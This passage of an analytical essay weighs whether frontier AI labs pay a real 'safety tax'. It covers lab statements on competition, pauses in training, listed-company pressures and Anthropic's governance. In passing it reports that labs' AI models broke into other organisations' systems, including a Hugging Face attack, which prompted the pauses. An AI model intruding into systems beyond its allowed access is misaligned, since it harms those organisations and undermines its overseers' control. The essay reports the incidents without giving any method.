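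If Anthropic chose the rule so that it could keep records for investigating attacks that only become visible across many requests, the rule would be a safety tax it accepted voluntarily. If a regulator imposed the rule for the same purpose, it would still be a safety tax, but it wouldn't show that a profitable lab volunteers to accept one. If the rule had some other legal purpose, it shouldn't count as a safety tax.

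Opus 5 had no such requirement, although it was nearly as capable as Fable, so the requirement probably did not come from a rule covering all frontier models. But a regulator could have imposed it on Fable alone, which the government had already forced off the market once. Because the requirement's origin is uncertain, Fable's weak sales are poor evidence of what safety measures cost.

### What the labs say about competition

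Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes this as part of a pattern of labs asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint they find hard to adopt alone. Pachocki also said the world would need powerful, aligned AI for defence, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026).

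In a November 30 post, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. It argued that shared rules would stop cautious labs from being left behind, and said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI also credited competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

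OpenAI has reason to emphasise the cost of pausing when it asks for rules that would bind its rivals, and to play it down when it talks to investors. In August it assured people that new models would arrive soon. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has accused tech companies of paying lobbyists to work against what they say in public. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits.

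The pauses are better evidence than these statements. Both labs stopped some training without waiting for an agreement, so competition didn't make every unilateral safety measure impossible. But they acted after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and they stopped for weeks rather than months. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the labs need "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of deciding case by case when to slow down.

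### Shareholders and buyers

Selling shares to the public could make such pauses harder. A listed company has to report its results every quarter, and a fall in its share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares. Labs have also committed to buying huge amounts of computing, which they would still have to pay for during a pause. OpenAI, which is preparing to go public, doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, so it depends on investors' patience. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom told Axios that market pressure would partly determine how long OpenAI's new safety effort lasts.

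Anthropic has tried to limit shareholders' influence. According to its prospectus, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of the board. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

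Under these rules, ordinary shareholders can't vote out the managers for accepting a costly delay. The rules don't set how much profit the managers should give up, and they don't protect the company from investors selling their shares. Anthropic's founders could also use this freedom to race instead of delaying.

The more hopeful view is that buyers will reward safety, since companies don't want agents that break into other people's systems. Nolan observed that OpenAI and Anthropic now seem to be competing over which takes safety more seriously. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's business share held steady and its revenue grew quickly. This is only weak evidence that customers don't care a great deal about safety, because Anthropic had similar incidents and a worried customer had no obviously safer frontier lab to move to. A better test would be an incident at one leading lab while its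 closest rival had a clean record.
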